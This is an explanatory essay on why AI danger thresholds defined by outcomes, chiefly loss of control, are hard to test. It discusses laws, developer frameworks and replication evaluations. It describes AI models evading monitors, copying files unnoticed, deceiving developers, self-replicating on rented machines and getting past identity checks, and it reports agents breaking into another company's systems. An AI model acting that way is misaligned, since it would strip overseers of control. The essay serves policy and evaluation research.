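# Why AI danger thresholds defined by outcomes are hard to turn into tests

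## What does an outcome-defined threshold say, and what does a test measure?

An AI danger threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or government treats a model as needing stronger safeguards. These thresholds apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They cover a few dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the automation of AI research, and the loss of human control over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic published early versions in 2023, and California and the European Union have since made thresholds part of their rules.

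Many of these thresholds are outcome-defined, meaning they describe something a system could bring about in the world, such as evading human control. Developers test models against them mostly with bounded tasks, which have a fixed starting state, permitted actions, a budget and a scoring rule. A score on these tasks does not by itself establish whether the danger is present, so someone has to argue from the score to that conclusion.

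### How the control thresholds read

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" by outcome. One form involves a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition covers only a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then sat idle would have evaded control in the ordinary sense, but it would matter under the statute only to the extent that harm on that scale was foreseeable.

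The statute defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not "evading" or "control". The legislature specified the outcome but left it to developers to translate it into thresholds. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework in which they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The statute also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour inside an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded, so deception that counts only as a test result there may be reportable elsewhere.

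The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which makers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying a number of deaths. The chapter sorts the sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do, such as evade oversight), propensities (what it tends to do, such as seek power) and affordances (roughly, the access it has where it runs, including tools, computing power and the degree of human oversight). An actual loss of control would ordinarily involve all three at once.

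Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model reaches it when it is good enough at discovering and using details of its own deployment, and at circumventing basic oversight, that "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Version 3.0, from September 2025, had nearly the same sentence under the name Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It also had a Level 2, for cases where the company could not detect or rule out a model undermining control even while monitoring its outputs. DeepMind labelled both levels as illustrative. The current version keeps the first under its new name and attaches a process to it, but has no equivalent of the second.

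OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for both the Californian and the European rules, joins the two legal formulas. Its loss-of-control category takes in the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, the evasion of a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI then describes three tiers:

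- At Tier 1 a model completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- At Tier 2 it is broadly equivalent to an expert on sustained work and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).
- At Tier 3 it outdoes the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

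One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that acquires resources despite active countermeasures. The company calls these tiers exploratory outside AI self-improvement. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes loss of control among its capability thresholds.

A more testable version of the idea predates all of these texts. In 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, asked whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight. Testers can break that question into tasks for a model, as they did in autonomous-replication tests, which check whether a model could set up and sustain copies of itself.

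### What follows when a model reaches a threshold

A threshold serves an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. Signatories of the EU Code commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary, add mitigations, and assess it again.

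The response a threshold triggers can be light or heavy. For a model at the stealth level, Google DeepMind promises to assess the remaining risk periodically, including from internal use, and to add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if that risk is unacceptable. A model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams would call for far more, including a safety case (a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe) and a much higher recommended level of security for the model's weights. Holding a model back takes time and costs money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and withholding a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, while the company works to meet its safety standards.

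An outcome-defined threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether its condition holds. OpenAI's 2025 framework set five criteria for the capabilities it would track: measurable, plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. Long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards, which are most of what a loss of control would involve, did not yet meet them, and OpenAI left them as research categories.

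The EU Code gives its signatories less discretion. For each risk it specifies, including loss of control, they must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. OpenAI's later document therefore has loss-of-control tiers, whether or not they are exploratory. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

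### Outcome, capability, risk, compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold, based on training compute, model capability, and risk, defined as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Outcome-defined thresholds are a fourth kind, because they name the harm or event but usually don't specify its likelihood.

| Set by | Example | What one must know to apply it |
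|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations makes a "frontier model" under SB 53 | The developer's own records |
| Capability | Can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, unaided (OpenAI, cyber Tier 3) | What the model can do at its best |
| Outcome | A model evades the control of its developer or user | What would happen in the world |
| Risk | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours in US aviation (Koessler and colleagues) | The probability and severity of the harm |

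Compute is easy to measure and forecast early but is a poor proxy for danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. California's and the EU's rules use it in roughly that way, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. Perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text, is also easy to measure. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested it as the nearest thing to a model's IQ.

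Risk sits at the opposite end. A limit on risk states directly what people care about, and it makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it happens to be running is acceptable. Regulators in other industries rely on such limits: in the British nuclear industry a member of the public may not face a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a strict numerical limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a division of labour. A company first sets a limit on risk, then models the pathways from a system's abilities to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. In symbols, if R(c) is the estimated risk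 from a model of capability c without extra safeguards, and R_max is the limit, the threshold is

c* = min { c : R(c) > R_max }.

The scheme uses risk to justify its thresholds and capability to make decisions. This is a sensible compromise where someone can draw at least a rough curve R(c) of risk as a function of capability. For loss of control, there is no record of such catastrophes to fit the curve to, so it would have to come almost entirely from expert judgment. The capability threshold would have the same weakness, even if the tests were excellent.

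Actual thresholds mix the four kinds. SB 53 is only partly a risk threshold, because it quantifies severity (50 people, $1 billion) but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Google DeepMind derives its critical levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. This resembles the procedure above, but without a stated R_max. Yet its biological and cyber levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes risk. One of its AI-research levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", substantially speeding up progress compared with historical rates. Taken literally, this means no test could show that a model had reached that level before the acceleration happened.

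### One task beside the threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants evidence about stealth. The following task is invented for illustration.

- Starting state: a simulated office network of three machines with no link to the internet. The model has an ordinary user's account on the first machine, which holds a two-gigabyte file. A monitoring program reads the log of commands.
- Permitted actions: any command on the first machine, and on whatever the model can reach from there. It cannot send email, make payments or talk to anyone.
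- Budget: 200 commands or two hours per attempt, whichever runs out first, and ten attempts.
- Scoring rule: an attempt succeeds if an exact copy of the file is on the third machine at the end and the monitor has raised no alert.

The instructions tell the model to do precisely this. Say it succeeds six times. The evaluator now knows something fairly exact about this model on this network, under this monitor and with this budget. Set beside "could evade human control", though, a good deal is missing:

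- People who respond. Human control includes staff who investigate, revoke passwords and unplug machines, whereas the monitor in the task applies the same rules on the tenth attempt as on the first.
- Time. The attempt ends once the copy is in place. Evading control means staying out of reach afterwards, for weeks or indefinitely, and paying for computers all the while.
- Access as it is in deployment. The evaluator chose the accounts and tools. A deployed model may have fewer, or it may have a company's credentials and a payment card.
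- A reason to do it. The model moved the file because someone asked it to, so the result bears on its capability and hardly at all on its propensity.
- Harm on the scale of SB 53, or any harm.
- The word "could". It ranges over every prompt, tool and setting in which someone might run the model, including software that people write for it next year.

A test battery, a set of tasks for one threshold, can narrow several of these gaps. Evaluators can extend the budget or hire live defenders to try to find the model. But each task still has to end at some point and be scored, and evaluators can only use the defenders available at the time.

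An evaluator can try to rule a threshold in, by showing that a model has reached it, or rule it out, by showing that it has not. If evading control requires the ability to move files unnoticed, a model that truly lacks that ability cannot evade control, but a model that has it may still lack everything else the outcome requires. OpenAI similarly says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The six successes therefore do not rule the threshold in, though they remove one argument for ruling it out.

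Ruling out a capability also depends on an unstated assumption. A score of zero shows that the model did not succeed, but ruling out the capability requires showing that it could not have. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. The result also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and a lower bound can rule out a capability only if we also know roughly how far above it the model's true ability might be. The EU Code calls for a safety margin that allows for this uncertainty.

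Tests can hardly show that a model has reached one of these thresholds, so companies have begun to act when they cannot rule it out. DeepMind built "cannot rule out" into the definition of its stealth level. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had. It also said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks for its model Astra, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. This caution is probably the right default while the tests are weak, but it makes the result depend on the evaluators' evidence as well as on the model. Two companies with identical models could give different answers, and the one with poorer tests would be more likely to report the threshold as reached.

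## Why do these thresholds stay vague?

Two evaluators with the same model and test results, however skilled, could still disagree about whether the model could evade human control, because one might picture it on a sealed test network and the other might picture it running a company's servers over a holiday weekend. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has reached it. Few outcome-defined thresholds would meet that standard. This may be because an outcome depends on much besides the model. The science of testing is also young, and some critics think the vagueness suits the companies that write the thresholds.

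### A model and its surroundings

Whether a model evades control depends on at least five things: how capable it is, how likely it is to use that ability against its overseers' wishes, what it can access, how long it has before the work ends or somebody intervenes, and how defenders respond if they notice something.

A typical capability test, like the file-copying task described earlier, measures ability and holds other factors constant. This lets evaluators compare two models' scores, which they couldn't do if each model had faced different defenders. Other tests measure propensity, such as how readily a model deceives. But according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), both kinds of test usually leave out the setting, including who is using the system and for what purpose.

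In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research separate the factors inside a model from those around it. They divide access into affordances, the resources a system can technically reach, and permissions, the actions its operators authorise. A model with tools to open cloud accounts and manage passwords can give itself more computing power, while an identical model without those tools has the same ability but cannot use it.

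A model's surroundings can therefore move it across a threshold even if its abilities stay the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would treat a model whose weights anyone can download as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary model, because more people can modify it and they can run it in more permissive conditions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars not fought between great powers raise the expected harm from loss of control, partly because they make people more likely to give AI systems risky access where mistakes are hard to detect. If that is right, a war could bring a model closer to causing the outcome without any change to its weights.

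*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". It traces the path from capabilities to harm through attackers, their targets and the targets' defences, all of which vary.

A little notation makes the gap in the wording easier to see. Let a be the model's ability and w everything else: its propensity, its access, the time it has and the defenders' response. Let P(a, w) be the probability of the outcome. A model "could" cause the outcome if

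P(a, w) ≥ p for at least one w in W,

where W is the set of situations that count and p is the lowest probability that counts. Threshold wordings usually leave both W and p open. If W includes a situation in which someone gives the model every administrator password and stops watching, a fairly weak model may qualify. If W includes only a closely watched deployment with few tools, a much stronger model may not. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability might possibly lead to large-scale harm and gave little weight to how likely that was. In this notation they were setting p close to zero, which can make a threshold too restrictive when other conditions would prevent the harm.

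### The same model with more room for error

A model's surroundings can greatly affect whether it completes a plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of success each time it tries one. If the first error ends the plan, the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the model may try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand, so the chance of completing the plan is 0.999^10, or about 99%.

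The result can fall anywhere in between, depending on how often defenders catch the model's errors. Suppose the model has three tries at each step, but defenders notice half of its errors and end the plan when they notice one. Each step then succeeds about 94.7% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 58% of the time.

| What follows an error | Chance the plan succeeds at 90% per try | Success rate per try needed for even odds |
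|---|---|---|
| The plan ends | 35% | 93% |
| Up to three tries per step, but defenders notice half of all errors and end the plan | 58% | 87% |
| Up to three tries per step, and nobody notices the errors | 99% | 59% |

To set a threshold, a company needs the last column. If it wanted safeguards once the plan was more likely than not to succeed, it would have to place its capability threshold at 93% in the first case and 59% in the last. A test of the individual steps would correctly give 90% in every row.

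These figures assume that every try is independent, but real errors often share a cause. If the model fails a step because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the second and third tries as well. If retries never help, the chance of success stays at 35%. Dependence between steps can instead raise the chance of success. If a model that manages one step always manages the rest, a single run through the plan succeeds 90% of the time. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. The ten-step figures therefore indicate the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size in any real plan.

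The room for error can also grow after the developer finishes testing, because someone can write software that checks each of the model's steps and repeats the ones that failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action when combined in a suitable workflow.

### Why authors name the outcome anyway

The people who set these thresholds presumably know that an outcome is hard to test. They name an outcome because they want to prevent it, and a capability matters only insofar as it might lead to that outcome. Defining a threshold by an outcome, like defining it by a level of risk, also avoids the mistake of singling out an ability that turns out to be harmless.

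A threshold defined by an outcome also covers routes to that outcome that nobody has listed. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to Google DeepMind's method of identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Their paper appears in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but the views are their own. They argue that there may be no minimal set. A model might help create an engineered pathogen by drawing on deep practical knowledge of biology, by learning whatever skills it needed, or by planning over long periods and delegating the work. A threshold that named only knowledge of biology would miss the other two routes.

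The same problem arises for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people might deliberately release a highly agentic system, one that pursues goals with little supervision. Such a system would not need to evade anyone, so California's phrase "evading the control" arguably leaves this case out, while the EU's broader wording could include it.

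But breadth makes a threshold harder to test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) requires that evaluators can measure a capability threshold without great difficulty, that it corresponds closely to a threat model, and that experts can agree on whether a result exceeds it. In the paper's example, an authority is worried about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. It limits its concern to the coming year and its own territory, and then to insiders, specifically software developers who already work at the facilities. It then chooses one skill to test, moving from machine to machine inside a network. The final threshold is that the model can write code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

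Experts could probably agree on whether a model meets that description. But the threshold no longer covers an attacker from outside, or an attack next year that exploits a different weakness. The authority in the example can accept these gaps because it has only one decision to make. A legislature writing a rule for all future frontier models has much less freedom to narrow the threshold.

Outcome thresholds face a trade-off between coverage and precision. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) says a classification should be reliable, so that different evaluators reach the same answer, and valid, so that the answer reflects the danger it is meant to capture. Narrowing a threshold tends to make it more reliable but less valid. For example, Anthropic's original 2023 policy counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model"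 that would not have happened without the model. This makes a catastrophe easier to attribute, but Kasirzadeh objects that it leaves out harm from several models acting together and cases where AI contributes to a catastrophe indirectly, such as by setting off an arms race.

A developer can try to keep the coverage of a broad threshold and still have an exact test by setting specific test scores beneath it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that does this. Its "High" threshold covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Beneath it are "indicative thresholds", which are test scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached that level. The company still has to judge whether a model that reaches the score has reached the "High" threshold.

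### Degrees of loss of control

Another approach is to define the outcome itself more precisely, and Stix and colleagues have gone furthest with this for loss of control. They first compared existing definitions and found that whether loss of control has already happened depends on small differences in wording. The EU's definition requires only that humans cannot "reliably direct" a model. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, an international expert review of the science, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the same case.

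The team then reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate an economic cost, and the estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The researchers sorted events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gave three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national risks.
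- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four scenarios belong here.

This makes events easier to classify. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* counts the incident as a loss of control. On the Apollo scale, it would be a deviation unless the losses exceeded $1.4 billion, so people who disagree about the label can at least see what they disagree about.

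The scale has weaknesses even for that purpose. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a short disaster from a long one of equal cost. They also note that loss of control can develop gradually, with no clear starting point. And a scale of consequences is little help in evaluating a model that has not yet caused any. The team found no consensus on which capabilities a model would need, what smaller abilities make them up, or what level of each would be dangerous. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a model must be able to copy itself. For these reasons, the team recommends acting on deployment context, affordances and permissions first.

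### Is the science too young?

On a more hopeful view, the vagueness comes from immature methods and will shrink as they improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on measuring AI capabilities and their real-world effects as immature and fragmented. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it named, covered the property's full scope, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment.

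No study did well enough to support a strong judgment that a property was present, and none had high external validity. The two studies on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the raters scored. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the ratings are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that experts could easily disagree when reading the same evidence.

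If immature science were the only reason these thresholds stay vague, evaluators' answers should converge as tests improve, even on a threshold as broad as "could evade human control". On the structural account, their answers will converge only once evaluators also agree on what access, time and defences to assume.

Work on cyber risk, where the methods are further along, fits the structural account better. Jackson and colleagues describe risk models that break an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each, and produce a range for the expected annual damage. The modellers need to know how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much harm a successful attack causes. A related method also includes the strength of defences. These models reduce vagueness by describing the surroundings in numbers. Other industries have reached precise estimates in cases such as nuclear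 reactors, where engineers could specify most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

Uuk and colleagues also suspect that better methods will not make every test realistic. For the most dangerous properties, they write, high external validity "may be structurally unachievable under responsible research practices". A fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would have to give it a real chance to escape.

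### Does vagueness suit the companies?

Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid making an honest estimate of total risk, because it would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. The frameworks also often qualified their firm commitments. OpenAI's 2023 framework restricted further development of models at its highest risk level, but it exempted "safety-enhancing development" and left the company to judge for itself whether other work was safe. Anthropic removed an earlier commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause.

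This account predicts that companies will be vaguest where a clear threshold would hurt them most, will keep the wording loose even when better tests become available, and will resolve doubtful cases in favour of release. The structural account predicts none of this, because it applies to every author alike.

The evidence that a wish for discretion keeps thresholds vague is mixed. The OpenAI and Anthropic examples concern what a company does after reaching a threshold, so they show that companies want discretion but not that this shaped the thresholds. California's legislature also left "evading" and "control" undefined, though it had no model to release. Companies have also resolved some doubtful cases against their own short-term interest, as OpenAI did when it treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had. Collman and colleagues say they "can only guess"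 at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit and motivated reasoning behind the gaps.

Precise wording would not remove the discretion either. Kasirzadeh warns that companies could push for a higher number of deaths in the definition of a catastrophe, so that their systems fall into a lower class. Koessler and colleagues describe an incentive to produce low estimates of risk, which would also favor putting systems in a lower class.

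Companies are most open to criticism where they could be more specific today and have chosen not to be. A company can say what access it assumes, how long the model has and which defenders it faces, even if it cannot yet measure the result well. It can also say how confident it must be before it considers an outcome ruled out. Collman and colleagues write of DeepMind's "cannot rule out" that if the company has some level of confidence in mind, it could easily say so. A threshold needs these details because outcomes depend on conditions outside the model, but that dependence doesn't explain why a company would leave them out.

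## How is an outcome turned into test tasks?

To test for an outcome, an evaluator has to replace it with something narrower, usually in several steps. For "evades human control", the evaluator describes how a model might do that, lists the abilities it would need, and then sets tasks with a pass mark to test those abilities. Each step requires judgement and loses part of the original outcome. The final score can accurately measure performance on the tasks and still be poor evidence about the outcome if an early judgement was wrong.

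### A template from cyber risk

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the whole chain for cyberattacks. They note that developers who offer test results as reassurance already rely on such an argument, often implicitly. The template is an inability argument, which aims to show that a model is safe even without safeguards because it lacks the ability to cause the harm.

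The developer starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into threat models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The model would have to make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, so the developer tests for that ability. The test uses proxy tasks that require the same skills, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system. To set the pass mark, researchers ideally measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on these exercises with only internet search to help them. If the model cannot raise a non-expert's score to an apprentice's, and the evaluators made a serious effort to get its best performance, the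 developer can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable risk under this threat model.

Two kinds of inference connect the outcome to the test tasks. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts, which works only if no part is missing. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the real thing with a claim about something similar, such as a practice system, which works only if the two are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues state what must be true at each step and the main reasons it might be false, such as the risk that a company eager to release a model will choose tasks the model does badly on. They assume several of the supporting claims without arguing for them, including that evaluators have identified every key source of underperformance on a test.

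There are too many threat models to test them all, so under the template, developers test at least the easiest ones, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. An AI model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. This approach assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models, but models can have quite different strengths from people.

The template fits loss of control less well than cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks, which evaluators can list from experience, from novel ones, which they may not foresee. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. Loss of control has never caused a catastrophe, so by this standard nearly every way it might happen is novel. The pass mark is also a problem, because researchers can recruit apprentices and measure their scores, but they have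 no human scores for a task like staying out of an AI company's reach while running on rented computers.

### From evading control to making copies

Evaluators have nevertheless taken the same steps for autonomous replication, in which a system sets up and sustains copies of itself. They have tested for it longer than for any other ability connected with loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) counts it among the "pre-requisites for evasion of control".

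The threat model is that a model with copies running in many places, and the money to pay for them, would be hard to shut down. Choosing this threat model leaves out others. For example, a model could stay on its developer's own machines and quietly weaken the oversight there without copying itself. Stix's team found that researchers disagree about whether a model has to be able to copy itself before humans can lose control of it. If it doesn't, a model could fail every replication test and still meet the threshold.

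Anthropic's treatment of replication shows how important this step is. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the company's policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 to a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, then dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. Models got better at replication tasks over the same years.

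The next step is to list the abilities that replication requires. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from ARC Evals, names three: acquiring resources, making copies, and adapting to new challenges in the wild. The researchers deliberately left escape from the developer out of the definition. ARC Evals, now called METR, made a similar choice in its 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. Its threat models include a thief who steals a model and sets it to work, so the model need not break out by itself. Leaving escape out is cautious, since the damage after a theft might be just as bad. But it also means that evaluators have dropped the part of the threshold about evading anyone before they write any tasks.

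Other groups drew up the list differently. Anthropic's version put more weight on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete working copy on other machines without supervision. That definition does not require the system to find or pay for the machines. In one of the scenarios, the agent is assigned to keep a service running under changing demand, and the evaluators watch whether it makes copies along the way. A model could easily meet this definition while falling well short of ARC Evals' definition.

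### Three sets of tasks

ARC Evals wrote 12 tasks and ran four agents on them, for 48 runs in total. Some tasks involved setting up and restarting the software that lets a model act as an agent. Staff graded each run by hand as complete, partly complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The researchers chose tasks that were easier than real replication. This makes sense for ruling an ability out, because a model that fails the easier tasks presumably can't replicate in reality. But such tasks stop being informative once models pass them, and the researchers warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk. Each agent had only one try at each task, so a single failure is very weak evidence. The overall pattern was more convincing, because all four agents struggled with the harder tasks.

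A researcher from the group, writing independently in *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, asked readers whether the difficulty of a proposed task list was "neither too early nor too late". If the tasks are too easy, a company pays for safeguards it doesn't need yet, and if they are too hard, a model may be dangerous well before it passes. The right difficulty depends on how performance on the tasks relates to the outcome, so nobody can find it by looking at the tasks alone.

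METR made the pass mark more explicit. Its protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks about four times as long, up to roughly 256 hours. Evaluators average the model's success rates within each level and add up the averages. If s_k is the average at level k, the score is

L = s_0 + s_1 + … + s_6,

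which converts to a horizon in hours, H = 4^L / 60. A model that completed every task of up to an hour and nothing longer would have L = 3 and a horizon of 64/60, or just over one hour.

METR set only one pass mark, a horizon below one hour. It considered it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing a model that met this mark, or scaling it up as much as fourfold, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. It did not feel able to defend any translation of higher scores into danger. Models have probably since exceeded one hour. In AISI's own tests, the best models of late 2023 completed software tasks of more than an hour less than 5% of the time, and those of mid-2025 did so more than 40% of the time. AISI's tasks were different from METR's, but a model that did this well on them would probably also score above one hour on METR's, where the protocol gives no firm guidance.

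A single number also hides the shape of a model's abilities. These are two of the invented profiles that METR uses to explain its score:

| Time the task takes a person | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
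| Horizon | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Model A's horizon is almost three times as long as Model B's, but only Model B ever completes work that would take a person weeks. If replication takes weeks of sustained work, and a system can fail a few times and still succeed, Model B is the greater concern. METR acknowledges that human working time is not a great measure of dangerous ability, and that its score doesn't account for how relevant each task is to the risk.

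AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests replication more directly. It has 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run there, and keeping it running. The tasks include simplified versions of passing an identity check and buying computing power from a cloud company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

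That 50% is a pass@10 score, the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so the model's success rate on a single try could be much lower. If the tries are independent, a rate of about 7% per try is enough to reach 50%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.933^10, or about 0.5. Whether to count all ten tries or only the first depends on how much room for error the model would have, as in the ten-step plan described earlier.

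AISI later reported scores over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best on obtaining money and computing power, and worse on installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

This is a large improvement, but the 60% is a success rate on simplified tasks, not the probability that a model could replicate in the real world. In December 2025, AISI wrote that models were "currently unlikely to succeed" in real conditions. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

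The average can also hide a step where models get stuck. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave identity checks for cloud computing as an example of a step models could not reliably get past. Yet obtaining computing power is one of the areas where models did best on RepliBench. The simplified tasks may have been easier than the real ones, or good results on other tasks may have made up for failures on identity checks.

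### What a failed step rules out

Failing a step rules out an outcome only if every route to that outcome includes the step. For example, models get stuck at identity checks, and a model that can't pass one can't open an account with a cloud company that requires it. But the model might break into other people's computers instead, or persuade someone to open the account.

A little set notation makes the condition exact. Let R_1, …, R_n be all the routes to the outcome, each written as the set of abilities it needs, and let F be the set of abilities the model lacks. The model's failures rule out the outcome if

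F ∩ R_i ≠ ∅ for every i,

meaning that the model lacks at least one ability on every route. One missing ability is enough if all the routes need it. Otherwise the evaluator has to find several, which together block every route. In both cases the conclusion is only as good as the list of routes, and the difficulty of completing that list is a weakness of inability arguments in general.

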